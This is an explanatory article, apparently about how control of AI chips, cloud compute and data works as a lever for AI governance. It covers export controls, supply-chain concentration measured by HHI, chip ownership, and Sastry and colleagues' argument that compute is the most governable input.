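# Control of Compute and Data in AI Governance, and What Happens When a Dominant Holder Defects

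## Compute, data and what makes an input a chokepoint

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power needed to build and run it. "Compute" means both this computing power and the hardware that supplies it. A government that decides who may buy the hardware can attach conditions to the sale. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips most useful for AI. Governments could in principle regulate AI through data too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI, which skilled people produce and combine.

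Proposals to govern AI in this way include laws, treaties, licence conditions and voluntary pledges. All of them rely on a holder, meaning a company or state that can grant or refuse the input, and on that holder remaining willing to refuse it.

### Training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model. A chatbot runs its network again for each word or word fragment of a reply.

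Both activities need large numbers of AI chips, high-end data-centre processors built for this work. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. A single H100 running at full speed would take a little over 3,000 years to complete a run of that size. Twenty thousand of them, the size of one cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe, would take about 58 days, and in practice longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. The chips also need very fast links, since each works on part of the calculation and must keep exchanging results with the rest.

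Running a single copy of a large model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen, but a popular service needs thousands because it has so many users. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates, now several years old, that inference took 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning and 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business. Losing access to compute therefore hampers a developer both in making new models and in serving the ones it has.

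### From raw materials to rented computing

Chip production starts with minerals. Refiners purify silicon for wafers, the thin discs on which chips are built. Chipmaking also uses smaller amounts of many other materials, and China responded to the US chip restrictions with export controls on some of them. Lithography machines then print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

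The factory that operates these machines usually makes chips that another company designed. Nvidia, an American firm, designs chips and has other companies make them, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds up the circuits layer by layer. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit and tests it.

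Server makers mount the finished units, often eight to a machine, and a data centre provides the building, network, cooling and electricity. An eight-chip H100 machine draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The last step is cloud rental. Most AI developers own too few chips for their needs, so they rent time on someone else's, which may be on another continent. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business.

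### The main kinds of data

Web text is the text of public pages that developers' programs collect, and it makes up most of the data used in a language model's early training. Licensed content is material, such as news archives or books, that a developer pays the rights holder to use. Human annotation is the work of people who label examples, write sample answers or grade a system's output. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that this industry was worth about $5 billion in 2023. User interactions are the questions, corrections and ratings that a company collects from people using its service.

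Anyone who has a file can copy it at almost no cost, and any number of people can use the copies at once, whereas a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. So controlling data depends much more on keeping it private, or on laws that punish copying, than controlling chips does.

### Chokepoints, bottlenecks and monopolies

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that users cannot bypass and that one or a few parties can choose to close. ASML's EUV lithography machines are an example. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer whom ASML turns away has no other supplier and is unlikely to find one soon. This makes ASML a dominant holder, meaning that others cannot replace what it withholds within the time that matters. How long that is depends on the purpose. A six-month delay might decide a race between two companies to release a model but mean little to a state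 that plans over decades.

An input that is scarce without anyone deciding to withhold it is a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, recounts that data centres along the M4 motorway helped to exhaust the capacity of the local grid in West London, and that from 2022 some housing developers heard they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Connections went to applicants in order of arrival, and nobody singled out the housing developers or used the queue to extract a promise from them.

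A change in the rules can turn a bottleneck into a chokepoint. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the Irish regulator now makes new data centre connections depend on the state of the local network and on whether the owner provides generation or storage to match the centre's demand. Capacity is scarce in Ireland, much as it is in London, but an identifiable body can now refuse a connection or set conditions for it. Many writers, including Marciniak as well as Sastry and colleagues, use "bottleneck" for both situations.

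A monopolist has power over price but normally wants to sell, so its customers suffer by paying too much, whereas the holder of a chokepoint may refuse to sell at any price. Competing firms with no power over price can still form a chokepoint if one government can forbid all of them to serve a customer. Opening up a monopoly may even strengthen a chokepoint. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts the history of SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that runs the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly position, and SWIFT had to adopt an open-access model. More institutions joined and came to depend on it, about 11,000 by 2016. Open access weakened SWIFT's own power to exclude institutions, but it increased the damage a government could do by ordering SWIFT to exclude them.

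### Ownership, jurisdiction and possession

A holder can control an input through ownership, legal jurisdiction or physical possession. Ownership means holding title, with the right to sell or lease. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules and punish those who break them. Possession means having the machine in one's building or under one's technical control. Possession is the most direct of the three. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can shut out its users by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply.

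Export control is the form of jurisdiction that matters most for compute. A seller must get a government licence before selling or transferring listed goods abroad. The exporter declares what the goods are, where they are going and who will use them, and the government grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. American controls also cover resale from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a November 2026 rule requires chip factories and packaging plants worldwide to get a US licence for certain advanced chips if the chip designer lacks approved or authorised status.

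An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, a Malaysian data centre houses and a Chinese firm rents. Several parties have different kinds of control over that chip.

| Party | Its hold on the chip | What it can do once the chip is running |
|---|---|---|
| American designer | No title after the sale, only contract terms | Refuse to supply more chips |
| US government | Jurisdiction that it claims wherever the chip goes | Demand a licence, penalise firms, block later shipments |
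| Taiwanese factory | Possession until shipment | Nothing to this chip |
| Malaysian government | Jurisdiction over the site | Order a disconnection, if Malaysian law provides for one |
| Owner of the building | Possession of the premises | Cut the power or the network |
| Cloud company that bought the chip | Ownership and control of the server | Close the customer's account |
| Chinese firm | A rental contract | Use the chip while the others allow it |

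A real case came close to this pattern in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese group Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. YTL denied that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers and said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously. Ownership was complicated because Speedmatrix had pledged its computing equipment as security to an Alibaba subsidiary that provided finance.

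The chips were in Malaysia, but the country had few laws that applied to them. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required a permit to ship American ones out of the country, and that its data centres need not disclose their end users. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would allow an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own use in the data centres, and his government was considering a new law, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

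American law also had a gap, because it restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, yet those companies had been able to rent capacity on the same chips in other countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, addressed this in the November rule, which it presented as aligning remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment (BIS, 2026). BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules had already forbidden such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about that claim, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

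Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, and analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the sector to shift towards them. The law thus makes ownership matter again, since two identical chips in neighbouring data halls can face different rules because their owners' parent companies are based in different countries.

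The same rule requires a licence anywhere in the world if the party supplying or transferring the chips knows that a data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. Because the requirement concerns use, it can apply to chips that arrived long ago. An operator must get authorisation before it starts renting installed chips to such a customer on that scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

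BIS cannot switch off a server in Malaysia. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that fail "face future export restrictions", which means losing the next delivery. Washington also put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms on its Entity List, a blacklist that bars them from buying advanced American chips. *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (The Straits Times, 24 November) reported that Malaysia then said it would advise its data centre operators not to host those firms, lease them space or provide them with services. Washington thus relied on a Malaysian ministry and data centre owners to carry out its decision. It can only make threats from abroad, and the owners, who can end a tenant's use of a chip in minutes, would lose rent by doing so.

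### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman describe how a few states can coerce others through networks that businesses built for their own convenience. New users tend to join the network most others already use, and large operators have lower costs, so traffic gathers at a few hubs, many of them in the United States. A state with authority over a hub can limit or penalise others' use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer could watch everyone else. Britain had both advantages before the First World War. Its position in trade, finance and insurance let its planners see where strategic goods were going, and it made extensive plans to use its hold on international communications against its adversaries'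 economies.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives. By that definition, a state can benefit from its position without cutting off access, if its threat to do so is credible.

A state gains little from a central position in a network if it lacks the domestic law to exploit it. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT's users and cut them off, if the allies agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions to make them exclude another country. Malaysia was in a still weaker position in November 2026 because it had the machines on its territory but no statute requiring their operators to name their customers.

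Farrell and Newman developed their argument from finance and the internet, and they doubt that it holds for commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. The chip supply chain, with its few suppliers, looks closer to their cases, at least for cutting off access. Watching how chips are used is harder, because a government learns little about a chip's later use from its sale. Licensing provides some of this information. BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them, and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. Cloud companies know more, since they have each customer's account and can measure how much computing it buys. But if a customer loses its American cloud account and moves to another supplier, the American company can no longer monitor its use.

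## Who holds the supply of compute

A buyer whom one supplier refuses will look for another. What a refusal achieves therefore depends on how many alternatives exist and how large they are. Competition authorities summarise both in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight. TSMC, for example, does about 90% of advanced packaging, which contributes 8,100 points. The other 10% would add only 100 points if one rival held all of it, or 10 points if ten rivals held 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would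 produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to having fewer than about five and a half equal suppliers.

### Concentration from cloud to gallium

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the main steps of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026.

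| Step | What the index counts | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
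| EUV lithography | Companies | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration scores are low where customers buy AI services and mostly much higher among the physical inputs. Akimitsu calls this a gradient and argues that competition policy wrongly focuses on the services end. A merger authority can block a deal between two cloud companies, but it has no power over a foreign refinery and cannot create a second maker of EUV machines. However, scores do not rise steadily toward the start of the supply chain. Cobalt refining scores lower than packaging although it comes earlier in the chain, and copper mining, at 1,206, is about as dispersed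 as the use of models.

Part of the gradient comes from a change of unit, because the index counts companies at one end of the chain and countries at the other. Counting countries throughout raises the low scores considerably. The three cloud companies with 63% of the market are all American, so their combined share alone gives the United States almost 4,000 points. For models, Akimitsu gives a country score of about 5,539 in 2026, but this rests on only 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models and American ones released 68, which gives a score of about 4,000. The country count is more useful for governance by export control, because a government can forbid all its companies at once from serving a customer. The number of companies matters more to a developer worried that its cloud provider might drop it.

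The figures also vary in quality. Akimitsu's paper is a single-author preprint, though its data and code are public. The shares for model use come from one day's figures on OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to many companies' models, so they leave out everyone who uses a chatbot directly. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. Taiwan's reported 92% share of leading-edge chip fabrication comes from a 2021 source, which predates TSMC's production in Arizona. There is no index for data, although Akimitsu lists data among the inputs to a trained model. These problems don't affect the highest scores much, because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines however one defines the market, and the gallium score relies on official American statistics.

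A supplier with a very high score may still have little effect on the price of the finished product. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip (Akimitsu calls its share negligible), a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1%. But a factory that could get no gallium could not make the parts that need it. Suppliers at this end of the chain therefore get their leverage from withholding the material.

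Geology explains little of China's position. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal. Gallium occurs in small amounts in the ore used to make alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds that mining is more concentrated than reserves, and that refining is more concentrated than mining wherever refining figures exist. Other countries could build refineries, but it would take years.

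### Links between companies

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to build a dataset of who supplies whom and who owns part of a customer, which market shares do not show. They started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, investments, acquisitions and licensing deals, month by month from November 2022. They ran a language model over each page twice to extract the relationships. By October 2026 the dataset drew on over 13,000 documents and covered about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers removed those that seldom appeared. They checked 50 records by hand. Forty-five agreed with the source on every point, one gave the wrong status for a deal, and they could not check the source for the other four.

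Google has the most recorded links (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations with SpringRank, which places a company higher the more it supplies others rather than buying from them. TSMC ranks first by this method, ahead of several chip and data-centre companies, while American government agencies appear near the bottom, as buyers.

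Their search for chokepoints is less successful. They divided the network into clusters of organisations that share many of the same partners, then counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. In the compute part of the network, Nvidia has 165 such partners, AMD 48 and TSMC 27. ASML is not in the top ten because it sells its EUV machines to only a handful of chipmakers, even though companies further down the supply chain depend on those machines. A company can also rank high when its customers have other suppliers.

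Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compute and hardware are the most concentrated at 0.054, followed by models (0.036) and data (0.026). Multiplied by 10,000, the compute figure would be 540, far below anything in Akimitsu's table, but the two measure different things. Cen and colleagues count documented relationships, so a chip order worth billions counts the same as a small partnership. Their data score therefore reflects how often companies announce data deals and doesn't measure how much data any of them holds.

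They conclude that concentration is rising over time, but the evidence is mixed. The most connected tenth of companies holds a growing share of the links, but the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration has also risen, which points to falling concentration. Both can happen when many small companies join a network. The top tenth then contains more companies, so its combined share can grow even as each leader's share shrinks.

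Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting companies affects all these results. Coverage is best around large model developers and worse for organisations far from them, for private contracts and for anything that English-language pages do not mention. The dataset is more reliable as a record of particular relationships, including many in which a supplier has a financial interest in its customer. It lists Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI in all 48 months, and in 39 of them one also supplies the other. Oracle took part in a $270 million funding round for the model developer Cohere in 2023, and by 2024 it was also providing cloud computing that Cohere used to train and run its models. A supplier with such a stake loses part of its own investment if it cuts the customer off.

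### Who owns the chips already running

Chipmakers and their suppliers control future deliveries, but the chips already delivered and running belong mostly to a few of their customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google leads with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These shares are based on computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, rather than numbers of chips. One chip of Google's seventh TPU generation counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an Nvidia H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

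With 25% for Google and 46% for the other four, the HHI for ownership must lie between about 1,150 and 1,700 if small owners are left out, as in Akimitsu's calculation. The installed stock is therefore roughly as concentrated by company as the cloud market, but it is far more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data, that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 5,300.

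About three quarters of Google's compute runs on TPUs, chips that it designs itself, and TPUs make up nearly a fifth of all AI compute sold since 2022. Akimitsu reports that a single company, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI chips. Both figures can be right only if they cover different periods or if the 86% excludes chips that companies design for their own use. In either case, Google depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, though it still relies on TSMC, which makes both companies' chips. Nvidia depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, its four or five largest customers have recently provided about half of its data-centre revenue.

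The ownership figures have wide margins of error. Epoch AI infers them from chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver chips to a server assembler, which can be weeks or months before the chips are in use. The figures also leave out smuggled chips, which makes the most difference for China. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

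OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic rents from a competitor, since Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, also develops models. Much of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to others or needs it for other products.

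A company that owns its machines can keep running them after a chipmaker refuses further sales, but a company that rents them loses access if its cloud provider closes the account. A government that wants to cut off a renter only needs to order the provider to do it.

### Whose law binds each holder

The largest owners of compute and the main chip designers are American companies, so the United States can regulate them directly. But the most concentrated steps in making chips are elsewhere. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean (the third, Micron, is American).

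The United States has leverage over these companies because its export rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology, and no leading chip factory works without American software and equipment. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes how the government can pressure a foreign manufacturer to drop a customer by threatening the manufacturer's own access to American equipment and software. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, after the United States extended a rule of this type to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. Taiwan also has its own export controls, and in 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on a list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply.

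ASML needs a Dutch licence to export an EUV machine, and the Dutch government has withheld that licence for China since 2019. In September 2023 it also began requiring a licence for the more advanced of ASML's older machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light. Japanese companies make much of the other equipment in a chip factory, such as the machines that coat and clean wafers, and Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Both governments acted after the United States had introduced its own controls and urged them to follow. When the United States extended its controls over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from several countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which left the Dutch and Japanese governments to control their own. The United States can press them to refuse a licence, and could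 try to apply its own law if they granted one, though that would strain its relations with two allies.

China's position in refining is simpler, because the refineries are on its territory and its government licenses their exports, as it has done for gallium since 2023.

American control over data centres abroad depends on who owns them. A US company such as Microsoft is subject to US law wherever it operates, and also to the law of the host country. The US can pressure a foreign owner, as in the Malaysian case, mainly by threatening to withhold further chips. That threat weakens if the owner has all the chips it wants or finds another supplier.

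American companies might try to escape these rules by moving abroad. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the president could stop them without asking Congress. To be free of American pressure, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. Export regulations cover the chips, because shipping controlled goods abroad counts as an export even without a sale, and the president can have the list of controlled goods changed. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers the money and much of the rest. It allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Leaving in secret would also be hard. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading developer would have to move millions,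 and it would need banks, shippers and cloud companies that are subject to American law.

A company could leave its machines behind and start again, but Redwood Research expects that it would lose its competitive position, because the government could also pressure foreign chipmakers not to supply it. Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute is in the United States supports this part of the argument, but the estimate covers all owners and is weak evidence about any one developer.

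The legal part is less certain. Redwood Research makes an argument about what the executive could and probably would do, but no court has ruled on such a case. The argument would be hardest to defend if a company moved to an allied country such as Canada, because the government would have to identify a foreign threat in that decision. Redwood Research expects courts to read the foreign-threat condition broadly. It also distinguishes the case from the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs, arguing that tariffs are taxes, while this would be an outright prohibition.

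Preventing a departure is also much easier than taking a company over. Redwood Research notes that under existing precedent a president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent. Export controls in general are similarly limited, because they let a government forbid a sale but not order ASML to build a machine for a particular customer or a cloud company to serve a particular customer. The table below therefore lists the states that can stop supply at each step, though they cannot always compel it.

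| Layer | Main holders | State with the most direct power to stop supply | Other states with a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium, graphite and rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | None of comparable weight |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | United States, through American technology in the machines |
| Other chipmaking equipment | A few American, Japanese and Dutch companies | The maker's home state | United States, through components and software |
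| Chip design software | Three companies with 74% of the market | United States | Germany, through Siemens' ownership of one of them |
| Leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | United States, through equipment and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron | United States, through equipment and software |
| AI chip design | Nvidia; Google for its own use | United States | Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips |
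| Installed chips in the United States | Mainly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | United States | None of comparable weight |
| Installed chips elsewhere | American cloud companies and local owners | The state where the data centre stands | United States, through American owners and future deliveries |

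## The argument of Sastry and colleagues that compute is governable

Controlling the supply of chips gives a government or company influence over AI only if developers badly need the chips and someone can find out who has them and keep them from others. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute meets both conditions, since it matters greatly for the most capable models and can feasibly be monitored and restricted. The nineteen authors, who worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes, concluded that where regulating the inputs to AI is justified at all, compute is the best input to regulate.

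### Why compute matters for the most capable models

The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the 13 years before the paper appeared. That is a little over 28 doublings, or one about every five and a half months, which Sastry and colleagues round to six. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which explains about six of the 28 doublings. The rest came from developers spending more to build larger clusters. Sastry and colleagues infer that extra compute reliably improved the models, because companies would be unlikely to have kept spending so much otherwise.

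These figures date from 2024, although Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still quotes them without an update. When the paper appeared, no publicly known model had reached the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, counted three or four systems above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25. The growth figure also depends on which systems count as notable. Epoch AI, which collected the data, looked for advances on the state of the art and for signs of importance such as more than 1,000 citations, but for models since 2020 it relied on its own judgement. The trend therefore describes the prominent models of each period and gives little information about the many smaller ones.

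The other main evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its developers use more compute, more data or a larger network. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss, which reflects how badly the model predicts the next word. The relationship has tended to follow a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 11% if b were 0.05. A developer that wants steady improvement must therefore keep multiplying its compute. With the same b, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have a loss about 12% higher, unless it had better algorithms or data. Sastry and colleagues report that later research changed the shape of the curves but still found strong returns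 to scale.

A regulator cannot tell from a lower loss what a model can do. Performance on a particular task sometimes jumps as models grow, even while the loss falls smoothly. Some researchers attribute the jumps partly to scoring, because a test may give no credit for a nearly correct answer to a maths question. Others reply that only the correct answer is useful in practice. Either way, a government can be fairly confident that a much larger training run will produce a better predictor of text, but much less confident about whether the model will be able to design a virus.

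For some historical support, Sastry and colleagues cite Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which observes that simple methods able to use more compute have repeatedly overtaken systems built on researchers' own knowledge. They also note that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had plenty of compute or large grants from organisations that did. Because these examples describe only what successful developers used, they don't show how far a developer without the same compute would fall behind. Later evidence from the export controls bears on that question.

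Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. Their counterexample is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outperformed humans after a training run of fewer than 10^23 operations. GPT-4's training run is estimated at 2 × 10^25 operations, at least 200 times as many. A specialised model of AlphaFold's size could be dangerous, but rules aimed at it would also cover much harmless work. The premise that compute is important therefore applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and Sastry and colleagues consider compute governance most suitable for risks from a small number of them.

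### Four properties of compute

The case for feasibility rests on four properties, one of which is detectability, or how easily an outsider can notice something. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and require permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images would probably show most of them, although an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. The larger difficulty is that the images would not show what the computers inside are doing. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so a government would need operators to report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns.

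Excludability is the ability to stop someone from using a thing. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, but nobody can do this with a published algorithm, because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. The operator of a computing cluster can expel hackers once it notices them, whereas the victim of a data theft cannot get the copy back. Exclusion still has gaps, and Sastry and colleagues mention smuggling, cloud rental and chips that the American rules did not cover. Control over chips also does little about existing models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who could never have afforded to train the model can run it.

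Compute is quantifiable, which makes it easier to write rules about. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's talent as directly. Citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favour older researchers.

Sastry and colleagues say that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is a stronger claim than the rest of their paper supports. Measuring a chip's capacity is simple, but working out how much of that capacity went into a particular model is harder, and they acknowledge that the methods were not fully standardised. They list trustworthy verification as an open research question, partly because an inspector counting chips in a data centre may learn things its owner wants to keep secret. Ansari found in 2026 that the American, European and British approaches had all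 relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A supply chain is concentrated when a few suppliers dominate key steps and others cannot quickly add capacity. Concentration strengthens the other properties. If almost all advanced chips come from one manufacturer, a government can trace them from that manufacturer and needs the cooperation of only a few companies to cut off a buyer. In 2020, TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Samsung made the rest.

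This property depends more on the market than the others do. A large cluster will need a lot of electricity whoever builds it, but a second maker of lithography machines could appear. Sastry and colleagues say that the facts about the supply chain "could change over time, potentially affecting governability". They also mention an argument that factories could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently.

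### How the inputs compare

The authors rate compute, the other inputs and the trained model itself on each property.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

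These ratings are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues do not explain what separates a high rating from a medium one or how they settled on each entry. Their discussion of excludability treats data and algorithms together, as easy to copy once public, yet the table rates data medium and algorithms low. The single rating for data also covers both public web pages and a company's private user records, which differ greatly in how hard they are to control.

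In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the paper's authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain that authorship does not imply agreement with every statement in the paper, so the ratings do not represent a poll of nineteen experts. They also note that several co-authors worked at OpenAI, and call it healthy to suspect a bias towards the interests of AI developers.

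Later measurements allow a partial check on the last column. Akimitsu's concentration scores support a high rating for lithography and packaging, but not for cloud infrastructure. The high rating for trained models is also hard to reconcile with the low score for the use of leading models. However, Sastry and colleagues may have been thinking of how many organisations can develop such models, a number they put in the tens. Cen and colleagues' count of relationships fits the low rating for data.

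Detectability and excludability are harder to measure, because they depend on how much effort one side puts into looking and the other into hiding. Stating the criteria would still help. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale and gives the top grade only to those with working prototypes or systems already in use. Where earlier sources disagreed, Ansari takes the more cautious view. Such grades also involve judgement, but a critic can dispute one by pointing to a prototype or the lack of one.

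The ranking of inputs does not depend much on the exact ratings. If compute dropped from high to medium on all four properties, it would still equal or exceed data, algorithms and talent on each. But the ranking only means that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs. Compute could still be too hard to govern for a particular purpose, such as verifying a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

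### Visibility

Sastry and colleagues expect control of compute to improve three government capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Governments can get this information in part by having cloud companies report it, since most developers rent their chips from them.

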